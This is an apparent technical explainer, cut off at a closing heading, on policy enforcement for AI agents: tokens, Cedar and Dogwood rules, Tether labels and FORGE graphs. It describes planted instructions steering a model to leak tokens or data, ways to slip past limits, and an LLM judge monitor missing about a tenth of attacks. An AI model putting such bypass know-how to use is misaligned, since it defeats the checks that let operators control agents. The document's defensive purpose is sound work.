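The retailer needs both kinds of decision. The token can establish that the agent may use the refund tool for this customer, and the policy engine can check the amount of each refund. The difference between the two kinds of decision shrinks as tokens become narrower. If the harness had to get a new token for every refund, with the amount written into it, the authorisation server would in effect decide on each call.

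MCP's extension also leaves the agent's identity unsettled. The IETF draft lets a client send a token for the agent along with the user's, but doesn't define how the identity provider should process the agent's token. The draft warns that a client could pair a valid user token with the token of an unrelated or less-trusted agent, and so obtain a grant that overstates the agent's authority. It also warns against treating the client's identity as the agent's, since one client application may run several agents with different jobs.

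### Which inputs a rule can rely on

A rule can rely on `sub` to identify the customer because the signing key stays with the server that issues the tokens. If anyone changes the customer number in a token, the signature check fails.

Suppose a developer instead gives the refund tool a `customer_id` argument and writes a rule that allows the refund if the order belongs to that customer. If a fraudster claims to be customer 3307 and the model enters 3307 as the argument, the rule allows a refund on that customer's order. A safer rule checks that the customer number in the token matches the order's owner in the order database. The model still chooses the order number, but it can't change who owns the order.

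A rule can safely check some arguments even though the model wrote them. If the amount is $38 and the enforcement point forwards exactly the call it checked, the payment system will pay $38. That may be the wrong amount for this customer, but it is the amount the rule checked. An argument such as `manager_approved: true` describes something outside the call and may be false. The rule should look up the approval in a system the model can't write to, such as the one where managers record approvals.

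In the Microsoft community post's design, the agent works out the action and its attributes from the user's request and sends them to the policy engine before it calls the tool. A misled agent could therefore check a purchase order for 40,000 and then create one for 70,000. ashwinijwaghmare7 insists that no route to a tool should bypass the check, but this doesn't guarantee that the check and the call contain the same amount. An enforcement point that builds the policy request from the actual tool call avoids the problem.

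A valid signature on a claim doesn't show that the customer wanted the refund, and an employee's role may have changed since the server issued the token. An ordinary token also works for whoever holds it, so the harness should keep tokens out of the text it sends to the model. Otherwise, a planted instruction could get the model to email one to an attacker. The IETF draft supports binding a token to a secret key, so that a thief can't use the token without the key.

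### Agent identities at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft gives agents identities through Entra, its login and directory service. In a preview that ashwinijwaghmare7 described in April 2026, each new agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, automatically gets an Entra identity. Administrators can manage these identities in Entra, which also logs the agents' activity. The identity shows which agent is calling, but the company still needs to check each action.

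Google Cloud treats agents as a new type of principal, separate from people and from the service accounts that ordinary programs use. According to Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM*, the platform automatically issues agents identities based on SPIFFE, an open standard for giving running programs cryptographic identities. These identities cover agents that act alone and agents that act for a user. For the second kind, Google announced a preview of a service that handles the user's credentials and tokens.

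Administrators can write rules that allow or deny access by a particular agent or group of agents. Another control, also in preview, sets limits that apply regardless of the permissions the agent inherits. The retailer could use it to keep the support agent out of payroll, even if someone mistakenly added the agent to a group with payroll access. These controls restrict the agent's permissions, but the retailer still has to supply the customer's permissions to intersect with them.

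### NIST's open questions

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to test existing identity standards on agents. The candidates include OAuth, MCP, SPIFFE and Next Generation Access Control, an attribute-based standard with built-in support for delegation. The project would produce a practice guide with example systems that NIST would build from commercial products.

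The paper sets no requirements and consists mostly of questions about how to handle delegation, how to tie an agent's identity to that of the person who approves its actions, and how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project would begin with agents inside enterprises and might cover public-facing ones later, so the retailer's customer-service agent may fall outside the first phase.

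Booth and colleagues also ask how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent assembled from several sources. Intersecting the user's permissions with the agent's doesn't settle this. A support employee and the agent may both be allowed to open any single order, but a list of every customer who bought a pregnancy test is far more sensitive than one order.

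## How is a rule for a single action written and checked?

Once a token has established which customer and which agent are behind a refund request, the policy engine needs a rule to apply to it. In Cedar, the retailer's refund rule could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.agent == "support-agent" &&
  resource.owner == principal &&
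  context.amount_cents <= 10000
};
```

`&&` means "and", so all three conditions after `when` must hold. Line by line, the rule reads:

| Line | Meaning | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| `permit` | Requests that match may go ahead | |
| `principal is Customer` | The request rests on a customer's authority | The token |
| `action == …` | The tool call is a refund | The tool's name in the call |
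| `resource is Order` | The refund applies to an order | The order number, which the model chose |
| `context.agent == …` | The support agent is acting for the customer | The token |
| `resource.owner == principal` | The order belongs to this customer | The order database |
| `context.amount_cents <= 10000` | The refund is at most $100 | The amount, which the model wrote |

For the cracked kettle, the enforcement point submits a refund of 3,800 cents on order 4417. Every line of the rule matches, so the engine returns Allow. At 38,000 cents, the last condition fails and the rule doesn't apply. Cedar doesn't look up the order's owner itself. The application must give the engine the relevant records, according to *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that presents the language.

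The amount is in cents because Cedar has no floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions. Cedar does have a decimal type, limited to four decimal places according to AWS's *Limitations*, but whole cents are simpler. The comparison sign also needs care. The sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to allow refunds of $500 or less, but it uses `<` instead of `<=`, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500.

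### How Cedar combines rules

Several rules may apply to one request. Cedar's documentation defines the result in three steps:

1. If any `forbid` rule applies, the engine returns Deny.
2. Otherwise, if at least one `permit` rule applies, the engine returns Allow.
3. Otherwise, the engine returns Deny.

Because of the last step, an empty set of rules blocks everything. Suppose the retailer now adds a rule against refunds on orders more than 90 days old:

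```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when { resource.age_days > 90 };
```

A $38 refund on a 120-day-old order matches both the permit and the forbid, so the engine returns Deny. Allowing such refunds would require changing the forbid, perhaps by adding an `unless` exception, because another permit would not override it. A refund covered by the exception would still need a permit.

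The order of Cedar rules doesn't affect the engine's answer, because a rule can't change data or refer to another rule. This helps when several teams write rules, because a security team can forbid something for the whole company without reading everyone else's permits. In an emergency, the single line `forbid (principal, action, resource);` blocks every tool, as AWS's *Common policy patterns* shows.

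Cutler and colleagues used Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, to prove that Cedar denies requests by default and that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. The proofs cover a model of Cedar, not the separate program that companies run. The developers compare the two on random inputs, and by 2024 this testing had found nearly two dozen bugs.

Cedar skips any rule it can't evaluate, which can allow an action that the rule was meant to forbid. Suppose the retailer forbids refunds on orders whose `fraud_flag` field is true, and some older orders have no such field. Cedar skips the rule for those orders, and the rule that permits refunds still applies, so the refund is allowed. Cedar's documentation argues that otherwise one faulty rule added to a hundred good ones could shut down the whole application. Cedar's response does list the rules that failed, so the retailer's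 enforcement point can block the refund itself if a forbid rule is among them. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification instead denies the action on any error.

Cedar's validator catches most of these faults before a rule goes live. It checks each rule against a schema, which lists the actions, record types and fields that exist, and it rejects a rule that reads an optional field without first testing for it. The author still has to choose the right test, because a forbid with `when { resource has fraud_flag && resource.fraud_flag }` passes the validator but doesn't block an order that lacks the field. A forbid with `unless { resource has fraud_flag && !resource.fraud_flag }` blocks that order.

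Cedar also has no verdict for "ask a person". When no permit applies, it returns Deny without listing a rule, so the enforcement point can't distinguish a $380 refund on the customer's own order from a refund on a stranger's order. The retailer could add a forbid rule for refunds above $100 on the customer's own orders. Cedar's response lists the forbid rules that caused a denial, so the enforcement point could refer a refund to staff when this rule is the only one listed.

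### Where the names in a rule come from

If the refund tool's real name is `process_refund`, a rule about `issue_refund` never matches. A permit with the wrong name blocks legitimate refunds, and a forbid with the wrong name blocks nothing. Amazon's gateway reduces this risk by generating the schema from the descriptions that tools publish through MCP. The refund tool's description might contain this:

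```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents"]
  }
}
```

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool becomes an action and its arguments become typed fields of `context.input`. A rule can therefore compare `context.input.amount_cents` with 10,000. The validator would reject that comparison if the tool's author had declared the amount as text. It also rejects rules about tools that don't exist. In AWS's *Policy create and update*, a rule permitting `nonExistentTool` fails with a message that no connected gateway defines the tool.

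The generated vocabulary is narrower than Cedar's because the resource is always the gateway, not an order. Plain Cedar rules there can use the caller's identity, the tool and its arguments, and AWS's *Policy authoring guide* shows that they can also use the time. But they can't look up who owns order 4417. The retailer would have to drop the line `resource.owner == principal` and check ownership in the refund tool instead, or the agent could refund other people's orders.

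The gateway also uses the rules to filter the list of tools it shows the agent. When the harness requests this list, the gateway has the customer's identity but no arguments yet. Cedar can partially evaluate the rules, treating the missing arguments as unknowns. The refund rule then reduces to "the amount is at most $100", which some refunds satisfy, so the refund tool stays on the list. If the same server offers a tool that deletes accounts and no rule permits it, Cedar returns Deny for any arguments, and the gateway leaves the tool out.

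Filtering mainly spares the agent some pointless attempts, since the gateway would evaluate and deny those calls anyway. AWS argues that filtering removes a whole class of risk, because a model can't try to call a tool it hasn't been shown. That is a little too strong, because a model could guess the tool's name or find it in a planted note.

### Checking every possible request

A developer can test a rule with sample requests, but the tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Cedar Analysis, a set of open-source tools from AWS, covers all possible requests at once by translating the rules into logical formulas. The refund rule becomes:

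```
action = issue_refund  AND  agent = support-agent
AND  owner = customer  AND  amount ≤ 10000
```

The formula for a whole set of rules is true when at least one permit's formula is true and every forbid's formula is false. The software passes a question about the formula to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. The "theories" let the solver reason about things like numbers and text. If the question is whether the refund rule can ever apply, the solver might return customer 2081 and an amount of 3,800, which the software turns into a sample request.

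AWS illustrates the method with mistakes in rules for a retailer's agent. In one, the author wants to allow refunds of up to $1,000 for gold and platinum customers but joins the two tiers with "and" instead of "or":

```
tier = Gold  AND  tier = Platinum  AND  amount ≤ 1000
```

A customer has only one tier, so no values make this formula true, and the software reports that the rule can never apply. This mistake blocks legitimate refunds when it occurs in a permit rule. It would be more dangerous in a forbid rule, which would never block anything.

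A rule can also apply to everything by accident. AWS's example permits a bulk discount if the order has at least 100 items, or fewer than 100, or if the customer is platinum. To test whether the rule always applies, the software asks the solver for a request that fails it:

```
quantity < 100  AND  quantity ≥ 100  AND  tier ≠ Platinum
```

The solver proves that no request fails the rule, because no number is both below 100 and at least 100. The agent may therefore apply the discount to any order.

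Conflicts between two rules are harder to spot by eye. Suppose one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. The permit has an effect only if some request satisfies it without also satisfying the forbid:

```
tier = Gold  AND  amount < 100
AND NOT (tier is Gold or Platinum  AND  amount < 500)
```

For a gold customer, the second line requires an amount of at least $500, which contradicts the first, so the forbid cancels the permit completely. The forbid's author probably meant to block refunds above $500. If the comparison in the forbid is reversed, a $38 refund satisfies the formula and the conflict disappears.

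AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* says that the analysis neither misses a violation nor raises a false alarm. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, gives computer-checked proofs of this for five kinds of question, assuming that the solver is correct and the data fit the schema. Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on eight sample applications published by Cedar's developers and found probable mistakes in three of them, such as a rule that another rule made redundant. The solver typically took less than 40 ms per question.

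In Amazon's gateway, an administrator can choose a strict mode that rejects a new rule if the analysis finds any problem with the rule or its effect on existing rules. Strict mode could reject the emergency forbid, since the analysis flags rules that deny everything. The retailer should test that rule before an emergency.

The analysis has no information about what the retailer intended. If somebody types 100000 cents instead of 10000, the rule lets the agent refund $1,000 instead of $100, but it contains no logical error for the analysis to find. AWS uses the same technique to check rules that a language model has translated from plain English and to compare a new set of rules with the old one.

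### Languages that allow more

Cedar's designers made this analysis possible by leaving things out. The language has no general loops and no regular expressions (a notation for patterns in text), so the solver can settle every formula that a valid rule produces. Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, has fewer restrictions. Suppose the retailer wants to limit a refund to the total price of the damaged items in an order. A Rego rule can add up the prices itself:

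```
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.action == "issue_refund"
  total := sum([item.price_cents | some item in input.damaged_items])
  input.amount_cents <= total
}
```

Cedar can't add up a list of unknown length, so the harness would have to calculate the total and send it as a single number. Rego can add up the list, but a solver analysing the rule would have to reason about lists of every length, and Cutler and colleagues warn that precise analysis of a highly expressive language may be impossible. The Rego author also has to make denial the default, as the first line of the example does, whereas Cedar does this automatically. An author who wants a forbid to override a permit has to write that logic in Rego too.

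Cutler and colleagues measured Cedar as 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three sample applications. Most of them worked at AWS, which developed Cedar, and both engines are fast compared with a call to a language model, so speed is a weak reason to choose Cedar. Its support for analyzing rules is a better reason. But a company that already has staff who write Rego, and whose rules depend on long lists, might reasonably choose Rego and rely on testing.

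Neither language has a built-in clause for what happens when a rule catches an action, although a Rego rule can return a custom result such as "ask a person". *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), an early rule language for agents, includes such a clause by giving each rule a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the model examine its own plan. In tests on agents that run code, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions.

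AgentSpec would suit the retailer less well than Cedar. It allows any action that no rule catches, so if the retailer forgot a rule, AgentSpec would let the action through, whereas Cedar would deny it. AgentSpec can also ask the user to approve an action, which makes sense for a personal assistant, but the retailer's agent would be asking the customer who wants the refund.

### Do such checks help agents finish their tasks?

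Blocking bad actions is useful only if the agent can still do its job. Reddy and colleagues tested this in their airline experiment, using a benchmark of 50 customer-service tasks in which another language model played the customer. Each agent attempted every task five times with the checks and five times without, and the benchmark scored each attempt by the final state of the database.

Each check was a small hand-written function. It received the tool's name, the arguments and the current database, and either allowed the call or rejected it with a reason the agent could use to try something else. If a check crashed, the call went ahead, much as Cedar skips a rule that causes an error.

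GPT-4o-mini's gain of about 12 percentage points was nearly the same in a repeat with 15 new attempts per task. The agent was also more consistent with the checks, succeeding in all five attempts on 26% of the tasks, up from 8%. On the 26 tasks where a check blocked at least one call, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

Reddy and colleagues then audited the blocks from several runs. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the call:

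| What the check required | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken must allow the cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| The agent must have read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage changes must follow the rules on free bags | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| The number of passengers must stay the same | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The cancellation check helped most on a task in which the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the checks succeeded in all 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. The check used only the booking in the database, so the customer's claims did not affect its result.

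The baggage check blocked 40 calls that the reference solution makes. Cedar Analysis would probably have missed this fault, because a rule can be free of contradictions and still misstate the company's policy. Finding it requires comparing the blocked calls with the right answers, as in this audit.

Even when a check correctly blocked a call, the agent sometimes still failed the task. On one task, the checks repeatedly rejected its calls, and it failed all five attempts. With GPT-5.2, the checks raised the overall success rate, but the agent did worse on three tasks where they blocked calls. On eight of the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. That drop could be due to chance, but much of it came from a bug that made a check reject corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

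The gain might be smaller elsewhere, since Reddy and colleagues tested the checks on the same tasks throughout. They also didn't test whether a firmer prompt would have worked as well, or how much the explanations helped. Explanations are easy to provide anyway. Strands Agents, an agent framework that can run Cedar before each tool call, tells the agent why a call was refused. For the retailer, the results support using a few rules for costly actions that its tools would otherwise carry out, and regularly auditing what each rule blocks.

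### Refunds that each stay under the limit

The airline check on whether the agent had already read a record depends on earlier events in the session. A Cedar rule is stateless, so its verdict depends only on the current request and the facts supplied with it.

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle gets a $38 refund and then asks for it again. If the second request contains the same customer, agent, order and amount, and the order record hasn't changed, the engine has to return the same verdict. After ten refunds the customer has received $380 for a $38 kettle, although a single request for $380 would have gone to staff. Lowering the limit doesn't prevent this, because the customer can make more requests for smaller amounts. Capping each refund at the order's price doesn't help either, because each refund equals that price.

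The retailer can fix this case if its order records include the amount already refunded, because the rule is then checked against different facts on the second request. But this covers only one order at a time, so a fraudster with twenty orders could claim $95 on each, a total of $1,900, and no single order record would show anything wrong.

To catch this, the rule needs access to a running total across orders. Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, provides running totals within a session. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cedar's formal analysis cannot be used on a set of rules with such conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

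## How can a rule depend on what the agent has already done?

A rule is stateful if its verdict also depends on what the agent has done or read before, such as how much it has refunded so far. An engine can support rules about totals, approvals and the order of steps by keeping a log of events that the rules can query. Leaks are harder to catch this way because data may pass through many steps before it leaves the company. Other systems therefore attach a sensitivity label that stays with the data as it moves.

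### Rules that query a log

Dogwood, which AWS released in August 2026, accepts every valid Cedar rule and adds a `when temporal` clause that can query earlier events in the same session. A session is a series of requests that the harness sends under one ID, such as one conversation with a customer. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) gives a path to such rules as one reason for adopting Cedar in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents.

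AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists three kinds of event. The engine records a `request` when it authorises a call, a `response` when the tool succeeds, and an `error` when the engine denies the call or the tool fails. All three contain the call's arguments, and a response also contains the tool's result. A rule can query these events in four main ways:

- `formerly within` tests whether a matching event happened in a given period.
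- `since within` tests whether a condition has held ever since some earlier event.
- `count` gives the number of matching events.
- `sum` adds up one of their fields, such as an amount.

AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that sells shares. A rule permits a sale only if an approval tool approved it within the past hour. The approval must name the same stock and the same number of shares, so an approval for 100 shares doesn't cover a sale of 1,000. The retailer could write a similar rule for refunds above $100, using a tool called `approve_refund` that asks a manager:

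```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"approve_refund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order_id: context.input.order_id,
    input.amount_cents: context.input.amount_cents,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The order and the amount in the approval must match those in the refund. `output.approved` is the manager's answer as the tool returned it, not an argument from the model. But the condition stays true for the whole hour, so one approval would allow the same refund several times. AWS prevents this with a `since` condition, which requires that no transfer has completed since the latest approval, so after each completed transfer the agent needs a new approval to make another.

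For the fraudster's twenty orders, the retailer can put a running total into its ordinary refund rule:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum cents for (cents: Long), (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
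          input.amount_cents: cents
        } && tp(t)))) == spent
    && spent <= 10000
};
```

The rule adds up the session's refund requests from the past 24 hours and compares the total with $100. The time point `t` distinguishes refunds of the same amount, so two refunds of $38 are counted separately. The total includes the current request, so the rule also refuses a single refund of $380 unless the approval rule permits it. Of the twenty claims for $95, the first passes. The second brings the total to $190, so the rule refuses it and the remaining claims, and the fraudster gets $95 instead of $1,900.

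The first two refund claims for the $38 kettle succeed, bringing the total to $76, but the third fails because it would raise the total to $114. The retailer therefore still needs to check how much it has already refunded on each order.

A rule can also compare a new call with an earlier result. One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned, which stops the agent from paying into an account number it made up. The retailer could likewise require that the lookup tool has already returned the order in this session. If that tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders, the rule also confirms that the customer owns the order, which a plain Cedar rule can't check in Amazon's gateway.

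### Three transfers at once

Agents often make several calls at the same time, and this can defeat a limit on a total. InfoQ describes an example from AWS in which an agent may transfer up to $5,000 in all and requests three transfers of $2,000 simultaneously. Suppose one version of the rule adds the current transfer to the completed ones, and another version adds up all the requests. The engine receives the three requests before any transfer has completed:

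| Transfer | Completed transfers plus this one | All requests, including this one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000: allow | $2,000: allow |
| 2 | $2,000: allow | $4,000: allow |
| 3 | $2,000: allow | $6,000: deny |

The version that uses completed transfers lets $6,000 through. If the agent had waited for each transfer to finish, both versions would have stopped the third one, so a developer who tests the calls one after another won't find the fault. The mistake can be as small as writing `response` instead of `request` in the rule.

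Counting requests has a drawback too, because the total includes refunds that the engine allowed but the payment system then rejected. A customer whose refund fails twice for technical reasons could use up the limit without receiving any money.

Some rules also have to use responses. AWS has a cool-down rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last one. If this rule matched requests, each transfer would match itself and the rule would block all of them. The rule that makes each approval good for one transfer uses responses for the same reason. But two transfers that arrive together could both use one approval, because neither has completed when the engine checks the other. The retailer could prevent this by numbering each approval and having the payment system accept each number only once.

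### The costs of keeping a log

A stateful rule depends on an accurate log. AWS keeps the log for customers of its gateway, but a company that builds its own engine around Dogwood has to produce one. According to InfoQ, this requires reliable timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between clients' histories. The log also contains the tools' arguments, such as customers' addresses, so the company has to decide how long to keep it. Checks may take longer as the log grows. AWS recommends the open-source interpreter only for exploring and testing the language.

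Losing Cedar's automated analysis is a serious drawback, but the retailer can recover part of that analysis. It could make a simplified copy of its rules by deleting every forbid that has a temporal condition and removing the temporal conditions from the permits. The copy is plain Cedar, and it allows at least everything the full rules allow. If the analysis proves that the copy never lets the support agent close an account, the full rules don't either. But this method can't show that the running total works, so the retailer would have to test that with sample sequences, including sequences that run at the same time.

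Session limits are also easy to reset. The program that calls the gateway chooses the session ID, and each new session starts with an empty history. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls is therefore not a security control against a determined caller. At the retailer, the harness chooses the ID, so the model can't change it directly. But if the harness starts a new session for each conversation, a customer can reset the $100 total by opening a new chat.

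A refund limit per customer needs a running total that is kept after the conversation ends. The payment system could keep this total, but it would have to add each refund when the request arrives. Otherwise, simultaneous refunds could exceed the limit again.

The gateway's quotas also limit a policy engine to 25 temporal rules, each with up to three temporal operators. No condition can look back more than 24 hours, so a fraudster who makes one claim a day would stay within the total even in a single long session. The gateway and its targets must also be in the same AWS account and region, and any other program between them has to forward a token that links the calls. Changing a temporal rule ends any open sessions.

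### Labels that travel with data

The retailer's nightly job, which emails customers about late parcels, could leak one customer's address to another. A rule that forbids emails after an order lookup would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the job, because every email follows a lookup. The rule has to depend on whose data the email may contain.

Information-flow control does this with labels, using mathematics that Dorothy Denning set out in 1976. The labels have an order from less to more restrictive. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, present a policy engine from Google that can work with any such order. Their experiments use four levels of confidentiality:

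```
Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret
```

When an agent combines data from two sources, the result gets the join (⊔) of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. With the four levels above, the join is the higher of the two labels, so Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive.

A label can also have several parts. Tether's experiments add a second order, Trusted < Untrusted, for data that an attacker may have written. The engine joins each part separately:

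```
(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted)
    = (Sensitive, Untrusted)
```

A report that combines an internal file with a stranger's text is thus both sensitive and untrusted, although neither source was both.

For its nightly job, the retailer could use sets of customers as labels. A larger set is more restrictive, and the join of two sets contains everyone in either. After the agent looks up an order from customer 2081, the text it works with has the label {2081}. A rule could allow an email to a customer only if the label contains no other customer, so the agent may write to 2081. If it next looks up an order from customer 3307, the label becomes {2081, 3307}, and the agent can't write to either customer.

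This prevents the leak, but it also stops the job after one customer, because the label grows with everything the agent reads. The harness would have to start with an empty context for each customer.

### The same upload before and after a copy

Tether is meant for agents that run commands on a computer. In its main example, a company has a sensitive list of its servers and a harmless status report. The agent may read the list and upload the report to an outside website, but must not send the list there. The rule allows an upload only if the file's label is Public.

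| Step | Label of the report before | Verdict | Label of the report after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| 2. Copy the server list into the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report again | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, but Tether returns different verdicts because step 2 copied the label along with the list. If the agent first copies the list through several temporary files, each copy keeps the label, and the same rule still blocks the upload. The agent can still upload files it copies from a public template, because those stay public.

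A Dogwood rule can catch the copy in step 2 if the agent uses a copying tool that names both files. But Dogwood has no labels, so each rule has to trace the file through the log, and a chain of two copies needs a different pattern from a single copy. Sistla and colleagues calculate that with *m* kinds of copying action, chains of up to *k* copies need *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns. Three kinds of action and up to four copies would need 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns. One broad rule could instead block uploads of any file the agent wrote after reading the server list, but it would also block uploads of the copies of the public template.

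Tether keeps a separate label for the agent's context. If a command prints the server list, the text enters the context, and the context's label becomes Sensitive. Tether then treats anything the model writes as sensitive, since the model may have used the list. A direct copy from file to file doesn't put the contents in the context, so the context's label doesn't change and the agent remains free to do other work.

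### Running a command to find out what it does

The text of a command doesn't show what a script it starts will do, so Tether runs each command in isolation first:

1. It creates a disposable layer over the computer's files, so that the command can read real files but its changes go only into the layer.
2. It records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
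3. It translates the recorded calls into a sequence of 11 basic actions, such as reading, copying and uploading a file.
4. The policy engine checks these actions against the rules and the current labels.
5. If the rules allow them, Tether releases the requests and applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards both.

System calls don't show exactly how a program used the data it read. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if the script wrote something unrelated. This can block harmless work, but it avoids missing a real transfer of data.

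The rules and the engine are in Lean, which Cedar's developers also used. Cedar Analysis answers questions about single requests, whereas Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24 rules for action sequences of any length:

- Secret data never enters the agent's context if the context starts without any.
- The agent can't gain administrator rights after it has read sensitive, secret or untrusted data.
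- The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- After reading sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it can't change any protected file except caches.
- Secret data stays on local machines, and sensitive data reaches only those and the application's own services.
- No data reaches a blocked network address.
- If a task has a list of permitted addresses, the agent can't contact any others outside the local network and the application's services.

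A language model tries to write each proof, and Lean checks it and rejects it if it is invalid. But the proofs concern the 11 basic actions. If the tracing software misses a system call, the engine may receive an incomplete account of what the command did. To find such gaps, the developers ran randomly generated workflows and had another model try to bypass the system on ten tasks. That model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the developers fixed the gaps.

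### Tether compared with an LLM judge

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding and system-administration agents. They limited the main test to runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. They also gave these runs to Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code that uses a language model to review proposed actions. They tested Auto Mode once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

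| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Tether blocked every attack, while Auto Mode, an LLM judge, missed about one in ten even when it had the policy. Auto Mode could also return different verdicts on the same run. But on the larger benchmark, LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy blocked 98.6% of attacks and fewer harmless runs than Tether (1.7% versus 5.0%).

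Tether blocked 74 harmless runs. In 50 of them, the agent edited a protected file though the task didn't call for it, and in 7 it contacted an address not declared in the task. Sistla and colleagues consider these denials correct, though the engine could prompt the user instead. In the other 17, about 1% of all harmless runs, a command such as a search opened secret or sensitive files, and Tether treated them as read by the agent.

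The choice of runs favours Tether because the test left out actions that Tether couldn't model. The developers also refined the policy on runs from these benchmarks, so it may do worse on new tasks.

Among the replayable runs outside the main test, 28.2% on the smaller benchmark and 22.1% on LinuxArena required a judgement about content. For example, an agent might make a harmful change to code in a file it's allowed to edit, and no label would reveal this. Another 36.3% on the smaller benchmark and 71.5% on LinuxArena involved databases or programs that kept running in the background. Tether can detect these and block them or ask the user, but it can't yet follow the data inside them. This would severely restrict a company whose agents use databases all day.

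The retailer's three tools have known effects, so the harness could label each tool's result without tracing system calls. Tether would be more useful to the retailer's programmers, whose agents run scripts.

### Following influence from one agent to another

Labels need more bookkeeping when several agents work together. Suppose the support agent reads a planted delivery note and then messages a second agent, which handles couriers. The courier agent looks up the customer's account history and proposes an email to an outside address. It never read the note, but the note may have influenced the email through the support agent's message.

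Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a system called FORGE for such cases. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another. A time-ordered log would place everything that happened earlier before the email, including the work of unrelated agents. The graph contains only links through which information could have travelled. FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a database query language, and the retailer's could look like this:

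```
Tainted(x) :- FromStranger(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).

Private(x) :- AccountData(x).
Private(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Private(y).

Deny(a) :- EmailToThirdParty(a), Tainted(a), Private(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it comes from a stranger or depends on another tainted event. The definition refers to itself, so it covers any number of steps:

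| Event | Depends on | Tainted | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The order lookup returns the planted note | | Yes | No |
| 2. The support agent writes to the courier agent | 1 | Yes | No |
| 3. The account lookup returns the history | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The courier agent proposes the email | 2, 3 | Yes | Yes |

The proposed email is both tainted and private, so FORGE blocks it. The courier agent could still email a courier about a parcel if the message didn't depend on account data.

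The same links can show whether an approval belongs to the agent that uses it. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a medical system whose agents look up drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. The policy requires each agent to get a new approval for every session. Agents made 40 unauthorised lookups in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, because with FORGE they received an explanation, asked for approval and tried again. All 15 runs gave the right answer with and without FORGE, but FORGE increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

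In simulated customer service, FORGE enforced rules that the agents also had in their instructions. It raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 percentage points on the airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.5. Reddy and colleagues also found a gain on airline tasks and little benefit on retail ones.

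### How much work tracking prevents

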